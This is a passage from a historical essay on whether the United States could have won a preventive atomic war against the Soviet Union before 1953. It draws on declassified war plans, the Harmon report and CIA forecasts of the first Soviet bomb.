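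The evidence is weaker for Truman himself than for his advisers. A president who believed that the United States was about to lose its decisive advantage would hardly have tried to cut its military budget eight months after the Soviet test. Ojserkis argues that Truman was worried about Soviet superiority in soldiers and tanks in Europe, and rearmed to close that gap rather than to exploit a lead in bombs before it disappeared. *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate* (Freedman and Michaels, 2019) describes American opinion in 1949 as contradictory. Americans increasingly saw the atomic bomb as a valuable asset, at least for a time, but also as a weapon suited to aggressors and at odds with their own traditions.

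The language of NSC 68 also needs some discounting. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later said its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of the government into a decision, a remark that gives the Air & Space Forces Association's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* (2004) its title. Nitze said in 1953 that he had wanted to win support for larger budgets, and he had hoped to make most of the paper public. These aims gave him a reason to exaggerate the danger, and may also have led him to state the moral case against preventive war more firmly than he would have in a paper for officials alone.

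American behaviour does not fit the pattern neatly either. Truman sent troops to Korea in June 1950, when the army was small and the build-up had not begun. In April 1951, during the period of supposed caution, he sent complete atomic weapons to Guam. The greater boldness of 1953 followed rearmament, but it also followed a change of president and two and a half years of an unpopular war. Either might have made Washington readier to threaten China, even if nobody there saw the American nuclear advantage as a wasting asset.

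## Could an atomic attack have defeated the Soviet Union?

Nitze's team rejected preventive war partly because it believed that bombing alone would not make Moscow capitulate. American officers had been studying whether bombing could defeat the Soviet Union since 1945, and by the spring of 1950 they had a series of war plans and two detailed studies. The answer depended on how many bombs the United States had, how many its crews could deliver, and how the Soviet government and army would respond.

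The answer also depended on what counted as defeat. In 1948 the National Security Council set war aims that went far beyond a ceasefire. The United States would end Soviet rule outside Russia's borders and ensure that no government left on Russian territory was strong enough to wage an aggressive war. An attack that ruined dozens of Soviet cities but left Stalin in power and his army occupying Paris would have achieved neither aim.

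### Bombs, bombers and bottlenecks

In September 1945 Major General Norstad of the air staff circulated a draft study of how many atomic bombs the United States would need (Norstad 1945). The study assumed that the country had to be ready to attack any other power or combination of powers. It picked out 66 Soviet cities, which together produced about 95 per cent of Soviet aircraft and 97 per cent of Soviet tanks.

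In 1946 the United States had very few atomic bombs to use against the Soviet Union. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012), the officers who wrote the first joint war plan that year had no reliable information about the stockpile, and they called for 196 bombs when the country had nine. The Defense Department has since declassified the yearly totals.

| Middle of the year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs called for in a war plan | Aircraft able to carry them, at selected dates |
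|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 (end of year) | 2 | | |
| 1946 | 9 | 196 (first joint plan) | |
| 1947 | 13 | | |
| 1948 | 50 | | About 30 |
| 1949 | 170 | 133 (Trojan) | |
| 1950 | 299 | 220 (Offtackle) | About 256 |
| 1951 | 438 | | |
| 1952 | 841 | | |
| 1953 | 1,169 | | |

For most of the monopoly, the United States could not have carried out an attack on the scale its planners had in mind. In 1946 or 1947, it would have had about a dozen weapons with which to bomb the Soviet Union. The stockpile did not exceed the number in the war plan then in effect until 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

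The first bottleneck was fissile material. Plutonium came from three reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and engineers shut one of them down from 1946 to 1948 because radiation was damaging it. In the spring of 1948 the United States tested new designs that got more bombs out of the same material, which largely explains the jump from 50 to 170 bombs in a year.

Assembly was slow too. The early bombs were stored as parts, and a team of about forty specialists needed around two days to put one together. In April 1950 Strategic Air Command (1950) described its plans to a conference of Air Force commanders in Puerto Rico. Bombers would first fly to storage sites in the United States to collect bombs and components. Five assembly teams would travel to Britain to prepare the weapons, and a sixth would go to Alaska. The first strike would come six days after the order to move.

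The bombs weighed about 10,000 pounds, so only large bombers could carry them, and those bombers needed special modification. In 1948 about thirty B-29s could carry atomic bombs, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico. By April 1950 Strategic Air Command had 512 bombers, half of them equipped to carry them.

Most of these aircraft could not reach their targets from the United States and return, so the plans relied on bases abroad. Strategic Air Command wanted eight airfields in Britain. Three of them had runways too short for B-29s and barely long enough for the newer B-50s, and only three of the eight had their essential equipment in place. A few machine guns provided the anti-aircraft defence. The B-36 could fly much further, but the command could not operate it through Alaska in midwinter, when temperatures fell below about minus 30 degrees.

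The crews were the weakest part of the force before 1949. *Bomber* (Meilinger, 2012) describes a mock attack on New York in May 1947. General George Kenney, the head of Strategic Air Command, ordered 180 aircraft to take part, but only 101 arrived. A second exercise against Chicago in August went worse. Kenney's deputy had ordered pilots, navigators and bombardiers to learn each other's jobs, which left them too little time to practise their own. Crews improved their scores by bombing from 15,000 feet, well below combat height, and by aiming at special radar reflectors on the Gulf Coast.

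During the Berlin blockade, Air Force chief of staff Vandenberg sent the aviator Charles Lindbergh to fly with Strategic Air Command crews. Lindbergh reported in September 1948 that the command's average pilot was less skilled than the average airline pilot. A week later Vandenberg dismissed Kenney, its commander, and replaced him with Lieutenant General Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japan. The United States had therefore gone through the most dangerous months of the Berlin crisis with about fifty bombs and a commander whom Vandenberg did not trust to deliver them.

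### The war plans from Pincher to Offtackle

The plans record how American officers expected any war with the Soviet Union to go. They all began with a Soviet attack, so they do not show what those officers would have done if the president had ordered a preventive war.

In the war plan Pincher, which went through four drafts between April and June 1946, the Soviet Union invades the Middle East and then, almost at once, Western Europe. The planners credited the Soviet Union with 113 divisions and its satellites with another 84, while the Western allies had 17. They expected to lose most of the continent and hoped to hold out in Italy or Spain. Meanwhile, bombers based in Britain, Egypt and India would attack Soviet transport, oil, tank and ball-bearing plants, much the same targets as in the bombing of Germany and Japan. The United States would also mobilise to invade the Soviet Union, although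 Gentile finds that the planners hoped a fast atomic offensive might make the invasion unnecessary.

The Joint Chiefs never formally approved Pincher. Gentile writes that they approved its successor, Broiler, in November 1947, but Air & Space Forces Magazine says the first plan they approved was Halfmoon, from 1948. Broiler's planners kept the early atomic offensive but assumed much smaller forces. They accepted that bombing urban industry would kill many civilians and treated this as a bonus.

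Planners kept returning to the question of whether to aim at Soviet factories or Soviet morale. In Crankshaft, another 1948 plan, they suggested that it might become advisable to try to break the enemy's will with massive attacks on the Soviet people. They then drew back from this idea because they thought nobody understood well enough how killing civilians would affect a population's will to fight.

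Trojan, which expanded Halfmoon in early 1949, was the first plan with a detailed list of targets. It assigned 133 bombs to 70 cities, including eight to Moscow and seven to Leningrad. Other accounts give 147 bombs, perhaps because they include a reserve. Bombers would attack 30 cities in the first two weeks while reconnaissance aircraft photographed the other 40. The whole attack would end within a month and use up most of the stockpile.

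Offtackle, which the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, called for 220 bombs. The planners no longer hoped that bombing might end the war. According to Holloway, they assumed that the atomic offensive would not stop the Soviet army, that the Allies would be too weak to hold Western Europe, and that they would have to fall back on Britain and North Africa. From there the Allies would bomb, build up their forces and fight their way back onto the continent, as they had in 1944. Holloway adds that Soviet planners in 1950 seem to have expected much the same war, though the evidence is fragmentary.

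Between mid-1946 and mid-1949 the stockpile grew almost nineteenfold, while the planners' expectations of what the bombs would achieve fell. The planners had learned more about the size of the task, and by late 1949 they also had the findings of a committee that had examined the bombing plan in detail.

### The Harmon report

In October 1948 Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs what the planned air offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), came on 12 May, three and a half months before the Soviet atomic test.

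Harmon and colleagues had instructions to assume that every bomb in Trojan reached its target, and they assumed an average bombing error of 3,000 feet. Their findings therefore describe the attack at its best, and the figures would have been lower if they had assumed that some bombers failed to get through.

On these assumptions the attack would have reduced Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It would have killed up to 2.7 million people, injured another 4 million, and made life far harder for the rest of the 28 million inhabitants of the 70 cities. The industrial loss would not have been permanent. German factories had maintained and even increased their output under bombing until 1944, and the committee expected Soviet managers to try the same methods, though less efficiently. It also expected them to have great difficulty, because the Soviet steel, oil and railway industries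 were already working at full capacity.

The average conceals large differences between industries.

| Industry | Share of capacity severely damaged |
|---|---|
| High-octane aviation fuel | 70–95% |
| Aircraft engines | 65–80% |
| Oil refining | 60–75% |
| Synthetic rubber | 50–60% |
| Aircraft assembly | 45–55% |
| Raw steel | 35–50% |
| Machine tools | 25–30% |
| Electric power | Negligible |

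The committee calculated these figures for individual plants. It also made a cruder estimate from the area of Soviet cities within range of the blasts, which gave a loss of only 20 to 30 per cent. Combining the two estimates, it arrived at 30 to 40 per cent. It admitted that its percentages were more precise than its knowledge justified. Some of its information came from the CIA's *Report to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1949), a compilation of readily available material.

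The findings about people and armies mattered more to the question of defeat than those about factories. The committee concluded that the bombing would not "bring about capitulation" or seriously weaken the Soviet leaders' control. It expected most Soviet citizens to see the bombing as proof of what their government had told them about foreigners, and to become more willing to fight. A minority might hope for liberation, but it would need outside help to make any difference. The bombing would also cause a brief psychological crisis, which the Allies could exploit only if they had forces ready.

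The bombing also would not stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, because the army already had its tanks, guns and ammunition and enough fuel for the early campaigns. After that, shortages, above all of fuel, would gradually weaken it. The officers could not say when these shortages would become critical, because they did not know how much fuel the Soviet Union had stored. They thought the Soviet high command would probably postpone or abandon some campaigns, but they could not predict which.

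Kennan guessed in 1947 that ten good hits might cripple the Soviet war effort. Harmon's officers assumed that the Air Force had thirteen times as many bombs and that every one would reach its target, but they still concluded that the Soviet Union could overrun Western Europe.

Yet the report described the bomb as the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and called the advantages of using it early in a war "transcending". It presented the bomb as one part of a long campaign that would also need armies, navies and propaganda. Its findings gave good reasons to use the bomb in a war already under way, but they also meant that anyone considering starting a war could not expect to decide it in the first month.

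The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the conclusions in July 1949, with several reservations. They pointed out that oil and some other industries would suffer far more than the average, and that so much damage in so short a time should slow recovery. They called the findings on morale "informed opinions" about a matter nobody could evaluate firmly. That was fair, since the committee had no evidence of how a dictatorship behaved under atomic attack. The finding about the Soviet advance is more secure because it depends on supplies the army already held.

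### How many bombers would get through

The Joint Chiefs first asked the Air Force to work out how many bombs would reach their targets. The Navy, which was competing with the Air Force for money and a share of the atomic mission, objected to the assumptions. The job then went to the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a new Pentagon office of officers and civilian scientists under Lieutenant General John Hull of the Army. The group examined Offtackle as the Air Force could have carried it out on 1 May 1950.

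Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*, in which a former nuclear weapons plant worker reviews the declassified text, is the fullest summary of the study available to general readers. It reports that the group expected 70 to 85 per cent of the aircraft carrying atomic bombs to drop them in the intended target area, and that reaching 80 per cent of the targets would use up about a third of the strike force.

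Daylight raids would bring much heavier losses. In one case the group analyzed, four days of massed attacks put 153 of the 220 bombs on the correct targets, but 222 aircraft were lost over enemy territory and another 27 came home beyond repair, together 55 per cent of the available force. The Air Force could have launched such an offensive only once, and would then have had too few aircraft for the conventional bombing planned to follow it. The group concluded that Offtackle as a whole was not feasible.

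The group knew very little about Soviet defences. Even in July 1950, six months after the group finished its work, Hull suggested sending B-36s to bomb Korea so that the Air Force could learn how they performed in combat. If Soviet fighters and radar were much better than the group assumed, its conclusion that the atomic offensive could succeed would no longer hold.

The group briefed Truman on 23 January 1950, eight days before he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and the review that became NSC 68. He therefore knew that most of the bombs would probably arrive, that the losses would be severe, and that his Air Force could not carry out the rest of the plan.

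### An estimate for 1949

Together, the two studies can be used to estimate what an attack in the summer of 1949, just before the monopoly ended, might have achieved. The calculation starts with Trojan's 133 bombs, applies the evaluation group's range for delivery, and reduces Harmon's figures for industry and deaths in proportion. Harmon's officers treated damage to the whole urban area as proportional to the number of bombs, but they warned that this would not be accurate for a single industry.

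| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs in the stockpile | 170 | 170 |
| Bombs assigned in Trojan | 133 | 133 |
| Share dropped in the target area | 70% | 85% |
| Bombs dropped in the target area | 93 | 113 |
| Industrial capacity lost | 21% | 34% |
| People killed | 1.9 million | 2.3 million |

The low figure combines the lower delivery rate with Harmon's 30 per cent, and the high figure combines the higher rate with 40 per cent. Both may be too high for 1949, because the evaluation group was judging the force of May 1950, after LeMay had spent another year training it. If only 56 per cent of the bombers had turned up, as in the exercise over New York, and 70 per cent of those had got through, about 52 bombs would have landed. Soviet industry would then have lost 12 to 16 per cent of its capacity.

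A better air force could have delivered more bombs, causing much more damage and killing many more people, but it would hardly have changed the outcome of the war. Harmon's officers expected the Soviet army to advance and the Soviet government to survive even if all 133 bombs reached their targets.

The United States would have needed about nine months to gather enough bombs for a second attack of the same size. After using 133 bombs it would have had 37 left, and its stockpile grew by 129 over the following twelve months, or about eleven a month. Germany had shown that a government could repair a great deal of damage in nine months.

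### What the airmen replied

Some airmen thought these studies too gloomy, and several of their objections had merit. The first concerned accuracy. In early 1949 some crews had missed by 8,000 to 10,000 feet, but LeMay trained them intensively on radar. By April 1950 the average error on a first approach to a target had dropped from about 5,000 to about 2,500 feet. Strategic Air Command considered a bomb effective out to 5,000 feet and told the conference in Puerto Rico that it was confident of hitting its targets. But it had measured these errors over American cities, where nobody was shooting at the bombers and the crews had good maps. It also still lacked the material to strike more than half of the 123 target areas it listed under Offtackle without sending reconnaissance aircraft first.

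Airmen could also argue for better targets, such as oil. By Harmon's figures, the offensive had a good chance of wrecking three-quarters of Soviet oil refining and all production of high-octane aviation fuel. An army and an air force cannot fight for long without fuel, so the average industrial loss may understate the military effect. Harmon's officers agreed that oil was the most attractive target and recommended considering it as the main objective. But the Soviet army might have had enough fuel in its depots to reach the Channel before the loss of the refineries mattered.

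Kenney's reply had the most bearing on preventive war. By April 1950 he headed the Air University, the parent body of Anderson's Air War College. After the conference, Kenney (1950) wrote to Vandenberg that everyone there had found Offtackle "decidedly unrealistic". Almost everyone agreed that if the United States waited for the Soviet Union to strike, it would lose Europe and very probably Britain. Kenney thought it almost inconceivable that the Allies could repeat the Normandy landing against defences the Soviets had had two or three years to organise.

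Kenney accepted the studies' bleak picture and used it to argue for acting sooner. He wanted the United States to reconsider its attitude to "what has been wrongly termed a preventive war" because, he said, the country was already at war. LeMay made a milder case to fellow commanders. He denied wanting to attack Russia tomorrow, but he thought the public should learn that the country did not have to take the first blow. He compared the choice to seeing a man start to swing a bat, which makes his position pre-emptive rather than preventive.

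An American first strike would have had advantages that the war plans lacked. The British airfields would have been intact, the Soviet air defences might have been unprepared, and the Soviet army would have been in its peacetime positions. But Harmon's officers had already assumed that every bomb would reach its target, so the first two advantages could not have improved much on their figures. The third might have given the West some extra weeks, but it would not have supplied the divisions the West lacked. Kenney does not explain in his letter how bombing Soviet cities would have kept the surviving Soviet troops out of Paris.

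Surprise would also have been hard to achieve. Strategic Air Command needed five days to move seven bomber groups overseas, along with fighters, tankers and assembly teams. It planned to put 349 bombers on British airfields before the first strike. Moscow had agents in Britain and might well have noticed the buildup. Moving the force gradually in peacetime would have been less conspicuous, but the British government would have had to cooperate, and it had good reason to fear the Soviet response.

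### How strong was the Soviet army?

The whole case against a quick victory rests on the Soviet army's ability to overrun Western Europe. In May 1949 the British foreign secretary and minister of defence sent the Cabinet a paper, *Economic War Potential of the U.S.S.R*. It put the Soviet armed forces at 4,060,000 people, including security troops, and Britain's at 785,000. Western planners usually spoke of about 175 Soviet divisions.

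These figures were probably too high. In 1960 Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet forces had shrunk to 2,874,000 by 1948. Differences in date and in the counting of security troops, who were not an invading army, may explain part of the gap. In the early 1980s the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that only about a third of the divisions were at full strength, that half of the army's transport was still horse-drawn in 1950, and that many of the troops in Eastern Europe were busy controlling the local population. By his account, the Soviet Union could not have launched the sudden invasion that the planners feared.

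A weaker Soviet army would still have faced very little opposition. Even if only a third of its 175 divisions were ready, it had nearly 60, against the 17 Western divisions that Pincher counted. Soviet divisions were smaller than American ones, which narrows the gap but does not close it. Western Europe was vulnerable mainly because the West had disarmed, which is why NSC 68's build-up included ground forces as well as bombs.

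Correcting the overestimate affects the case for preventive war in two opposite ways. A weaker Soviet army would have made an immediate war less damaging, because the West might have held part of the continent. But it would also have made a later Soviet attack less likely, which lowers p and weakens the reason for fighting. An advocate of preventive war could not use the low figure to argue that an immediate war would do less damage and the high one to argue that a later Soviet attack was likely.

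The relative weakness of the Soviet economy is a better reason to think that the United States would eventually have won. The British paper, like NSC 68, put American national income at three to four times the Soviet figure. In the covering memorandum, *Soviet Industrial Potential* (1949), ministers told the Cabinet that the Soviet economy could support a short major war but, until about 1957, perhaps not a long one with heavy losses. An atomic attack in 1949 would therefore probably have started a war that the West could win only after losing much of Europe and fighting for years.

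### What had changed by 1952 and 1953

The stockpile grew almost sevenfold between the middle of 1949 and the middle of 1953. Harmon's officers had calculated that Trojan's 133 bombs would do medium or heavy damage to about 19 per cent of the urban area in Soviet cities of more than 50,000 people. If damage rose in proportion, about 700 bombs would do the same to all of that area. If the United States had been able to deliver 70 to 85 per cent of its stockpile, it could have dropped 589 to 715 bombs in 1952 and 818 to 994 in 1953.

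This is only a rough guide. Later bombs would often have fallen on areas already in ruins, and the Air Force would never have used the entire stockpile on cities, but the newer bombs were more powerful than those Harmon considered. By 1953 the United States could probably have destroyed the Soviet Union as an industrial country, which it plainly could not have done in 1949. The historian David Rosenberg later published documents on the war plans of 1954 and 1955, including the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's *Briefing of WSEG Report No. 12*. He took his title from an officer's impression that the attack would leave the Soviet Union a "smoking, radiating ruin at the end of two hours".

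The threat to Western Europe had also changed. Fighters could carry the smaller bombs available from about 1950, and by early 1952 NATO's commander in Europe had 80 atomic weapons assigned to him. He could have used them against Soviet airfields, supply lines and columns of troops, which Trojan had not targeted. This capability weakened the most reliable of Harmon's findings, though the fighting would have taken place on the territory of the allies the United States meant to protect.

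The bombers might not have reached their targets. Over Korea in October 1951, Soviet-built MiG-15 jets shot down so many B-29s that the Air Force stopped sending the bombers out by day. Jet bombers were only beginning to replace the B-29s in 1953.

In 1949 the United States could have attacked without fear of atomic retaliation, but it had too few bombs to win quickly. By 1953 it had enough, but the Soviet Union had bombs of its own and aircraft that could reach London and the British airfields from which most of the American bombers were supposed to take off.

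## Did Washington know when the monopoly would end and where the Soviet plants were?

The United States could attack without risking atomic retaliation only before the Soviet Union had a bomb, so anyone planning an attack needed a fair idea of when the first Soviet bomb would be ready. To prevent that bomb by destroying the plants, they also needed to know where the plants were. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb in about 1953 and had not located the reactor that was making the plutonium.

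### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

The longest forecast came from General Groves, who thought in 1945 that the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, because the United States and Britain were buying up the best uranium ore and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Many scientists expected it to take much less time. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, told Stimson in September 1944 that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. Physicists everywhere had known the basic science before the war, so secrecy could protect only the engineering.

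After 1946, the CIA and its immediate forerunner made the forecasts. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these forecasts up to the week of the Soviet test.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | After three or four years' work |
| 1945 | Groves | After as long as twenty years |
| October 1946 | CIA's forerunner | Between 1950 and 1953 |
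| June 1947 | CIA's forerunner | January 1950 at the earliest |
| December 1947 | CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days after the last of these. The analysts had warned in 1946 that their estimates were "at best educated guesswork", but as they learned more, they became more confident in a date that was nearly four years too late.

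The forecast of June 1947, which came closest, was based on the American timetable. The first American bomb had exploded in July 1945, 31 months after the first American reactor started in December 1942. The analysts thought the Soviet Union had at most a small experimental reactor in June 1947. If it then moved as fast as the Americans had, it would have a bomb in January 1950. The first Soviet experimental reactor had actually started in December 1946, and 31 months from then was July 1949. American experience was a very good guide to this stage of the work, although Steury argues that it was a poor guide to the Soviet project. The analysts went wrong when they found reasons to expect the Soviets to be slower.

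### Uranium, heavy water and espionage

Their main reason was uranium. The United States had access to ore that was at least half uranium, while much Soviet ore contained only 1 or 2 per cent. Washington and London had bought control of most foreign supplies, and from 1946 they restricted exports of ore-processing equipment. The analysts based their estimates of Soviet reserves on prewar geological surveys. But the Soviet Union could still build a bomb from poor ore at greater expense, and Stalin was willing to pay. By 1946 his engineers were also mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence had no direct evidence of.

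Better information was available from January 1947, when a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no known use on such a scale except to extract uranium metal from its ore, and 30 tons was enough to produce 60 tons of metal. At that rate the known Soviet uranium reserves would have run out in less than four years. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not sustain so large a programme and that the programme was going badly, when they might have concluded that the reserves were larger than they thought.

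They had some grounds for thinking so. In a July 1948 memorandum, included in the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Truman that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed the previous summer by the project's lack of progress. The report was probably true. According to Holloway, the Soviet government set a target in 1946 of building a bomb by around the beginning of 1948, and missed it by twenty months. Even so, the bomb came years earlier than the CIA had predicted.

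By July 1949 the agencies had raised their estimates of Soviet uranium and believed that the main constraint was now the material used to slow down neutrons in a reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs either very pure graphite or heavy water for this. In a note published by the National Security Archive, Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained that the agencies had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. If the Soviets used only heavy water, he wrote, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. He added that nobody could rule out a graphite reactor, and that the Soviets seemed to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium.

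The Soviets had chosen graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, told Stalin in 1946 that graphite would be quicker. American analysts had found real evidence of heavy-water production, but they used it to estimate when the Soviets would have a bomb, even though that bomb did not depend on heavy water.

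They also did not account for espionage. Soviet agents had obtained secrets from inside the Manhattan Project, above all through the physicist Klaus Fuchs. As late as July 1950, five months after Fuchs's arrest, the CIA still held that the Soviet project had gained nothing from spying. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents on the test, estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they might have had the bomb in 1950 or 1951, still well before mid-1953. Espionage therefore explains at most about half of the CIA's error, and the assumptions about materials probably explain most of the rest.

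Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter on 29 September 1949 of an "almost total failure" and traced it to reliance on geology. The CIA's analytical office had written about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them solely about the Soviet atomic project.

### How the Air Force detected the test

Washington learned of the test because a few officials had insisted on monitoring for Soviet tests years before the forecasts made it seem necessary. In September 1947 Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, gave the Air Force the job of detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. By the spring of 1949 weather aircraft were routinely carrying filter papers that trapped radioactive dust.

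On 3 September one of these aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska. Doyle Northrup, the programme's technical director, and Donald Rock later described what followed in an account published by the National Security Archive. A filter exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet gave 85 counts a minute on a Geiger counter. The threshold for an alert had been lowered from 100 to 50 a month earlier. A second filter from the same flight gave 153. The network had already raised 111 alerts, all from natural causes. A chart at the Washington centre still showed 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet test.

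The staff measured the filter's radioactivity every hour, and it fell at the rate they would expect from freshly split atoms. Over the next two weeks, 92 special flights between Guam, the North Pole and Britain collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Different products of fission decay at different speeds, so chemists could work out from their proportions when the atoms had split. Meteorologists then traced the winds back from the samples to Asia. The British collected their own samples north of Scotland, and the Navy found debris in rainwater.

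There were still reasons for doubt. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, listed volcanic activity and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford as other possible causes. A Soviet reactor accident might also have released fission products. No seismic or acoustic station had reported an explosion, and everyone had been told not to expect a Soviet bomb for years. Burr notes that on 20 September, three days before Truman's announcement, the CIA's analytical office issued a paper repeating mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

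A panel under Bush, which included Oppenheimer, reviewed the evidence. It found most explanations other than a bomb test technically unlikely, and the few that fitted the data would still have required enough plutonium for a bomb. Later work confirmed the panel's verdict. Plutonium recovered from rainwater in Alaska had the composition that an explosion would produce, and analysts who rechecked the acoustic records found faint signals from Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

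A State Department memorandum published by the National Security Archive records that on 21 September Truman was not ready to announce the news, and that Acheson and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, advised against announcing it then. On the morning of 23 September officials were discussing whether to wait a few days for further analysis when a rumour of the test reached the press, and the White House made the announcement at once. Truman seems to have remained doubtful long afterwards. In January 1953, days after leaving office, he told a reporter he was not convinced that the Soviet Union had a workable bomb.

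In October Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee, "I don't think we were taken by surprise," because the estimate was off by only a few months. That was true of the earliest possible date in the estimate. The committee's chairman then read out the most probable date, which Senator Eugene Millikin called a "very bad mis-estimate".

### Where the reactors and laboratories were

The detection network could show that a bomb had exploded somewhere in Asia, but not where the Soviet Union had made it. After the test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* placed the explosion "somewhere in Siberia" and inferred from it that at least one plutonium reactor had been running since about October 1948.

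Washington learned about particular sites mostly from the German scientists whom the Soviet Union had recruited in 1945. In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, Henry Lowenhaupt describes how he and his colleagues in American intelligence followed them through informers, defectors and intercepted letters home.

| Site | Work done there | What Western intelligence learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sukhumi area, Black Sea coast | Research on separating uranium isotopes | German groups there by February 1946 |
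| Elektrostal, near Moscow | Uranium metal | Location in 1946; large-scale production confirmed in 1947 |
| Laboratories in Moscow | Isotope separation and other research | Details from a defector in 1949 |
| Chirchik, near Tashkent | Heavy water | Rumours of an "atomic energy plant" in 1949 |
| Kyshtym area, southern Urals | Plutonium reactor | A German group traced to the area in 1951 |

The breakthrough on Kyshtym came when British analysts used letters about the weather to trace a group of German biophysicists who had left Elektrostal in 1948. Censors had removed every place name from the letters but left in remarks about rain and snow. The analysts compared the weather described on particular days with Soviet weather charts until only one stretch of the Urals fitted. They then used a colleague's description of his train journey to narrow the area to within 20 miles of Kyshtym. They had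 located the scientists but not the reactor, although it made sense for a laboratory studying radiation to be near one.

Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, explains that the Soviet government hid its main weapons plants in closed cities deep in the interior, which appeared on no map, partly so that the plants would survive an atomic attack. In November 1945 Kurchatov asked for the plutonium plant to be built beside a lake, because steam from cooling towers might reveal it. When others objected that a lake would help enemy navigators, he answered that the district was full of lakes of a similar shape. U-2s first photographed a Soviet nuclear plant in August 1957, as Lowenhaupt recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods*. According to Bukharin, no aircraft flew over the finished plutonium plant until 1960, when Gary Powers's U-2 did so on the day a Soviet missile shot it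 down.

### Could bombers have destroyed the atomic plants alone?

A strike on the Soviet atomic plants would have needed only a handful of bombs, while the war plans called for dropping more than a hundred on cities. The United States had about fifty bombs in the middle of 1948, when the Soviet Union relied on a single plutonium reactor. If American bombers had destroyed that reactor before it made enough plutonium for a bomb, there would have been no test in August 1949. The Soviet reliance on one reactor is the best argument for a limited preventive attack.

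But nobody in Washington could have drawn up a complete target list. In 1948 a planner could have named Elektrostal, the laboratories near Sukhumi, the Bitterfeld works and the uranium mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia. The mines would have looked like excellent targets, since according to Arneson's note, mines outside the Soviet Union produced more than four-fifths of its uranium. Attacking them would have killed Germans and Czechs and left the Soviet Union with its existing ore, its mines at home and the reactor. A planner who trusted the evidence about heavy water might have attacked the heavy-water plants instead and missed the reactor. Israel could destroy the Osirak reactor in a single raid because it knew exactly where it was.

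If American bombers had managed to find and destroy the reactor in the summer of 1948, they might have delayed the first Soviet test by about eighteen months, to the beginning of 1951. This rough estimate assumes that rebuilding would have taken as long as the original work, which began at the site in about 1947 and led to a test roughly two and a half years later. War would have made rebuilding harder, but engineers who had already built one reactor might have built the next faster. To delay the Soviet Union for longer, the United States would have had to find and bomb each replacement.

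Most of the people and their knowledge would have survived. Kurchatov's colleagues had working designs, some of them from American secrets, and they knew that a bomb was possible. Many worked in Moscow, so trying to kill them would have meant bombing the capital, which would not have been a limited strike. The Soviet army would also have been untouched, and Stalin would have had good reason to send it west.

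After August 1949 the bombers would also have had to find any finished weapons. According to Holloway's dates, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November, so it probably had no usable bomb for some weeks after Truman's announcement, but American planners could not know that. In September 1950 Anderson boasted that he could break up five atomic "nests" in a week, but Western intelligence did not trace anyone to the area around the most important one until months later.

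### The 1950 dispute over whether the Soviet bomb made war likelier

The agencies also disagreed about what the Soviet Union would do with its bomb. They began a joint study in October 1949 but could not agree on a text, so in April 1950 the CIA published its own view, *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, with the objections attached. The Atomic Energy Commission's intelligence director agreed with the estimate. The intelligence branches of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all dissented, on different grounds.

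The CIA saw no firm basis for assuming that Moscow meant to start a war with a potentially stronger United States. It thought Soviet leaders preferred to spread Communism through revolution and that the bomb was unlikely to change this. The danger would grow if they came to believe that a surprise attack could cripple American retaliation. The CIA expected them to have 100 bombs during 1953 and 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. It thought 200 might be enough to knock the United States out of a war. Even then, it expected Soviet leaders to want a better bomber before attacking, and to want to be virtually certain of achieving surprise and preventing retaliation.

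The State Department's analysts thought the paper put the burden of proof in the wrong place. They had no evidence that Moscow planned an attack, but they did not take this as a sign of peaceful intentions. In their view, Soviet leaders would attack whenever it looked advantageous, and the bomb "may have decisively changed" that calculation. Army intelligence wanted the paper withdrawn because it played down the threat. Naval intelligence broadly accepted the analysis but not the conclusions, and thought any major war would be planned rather than the result of a blunder.

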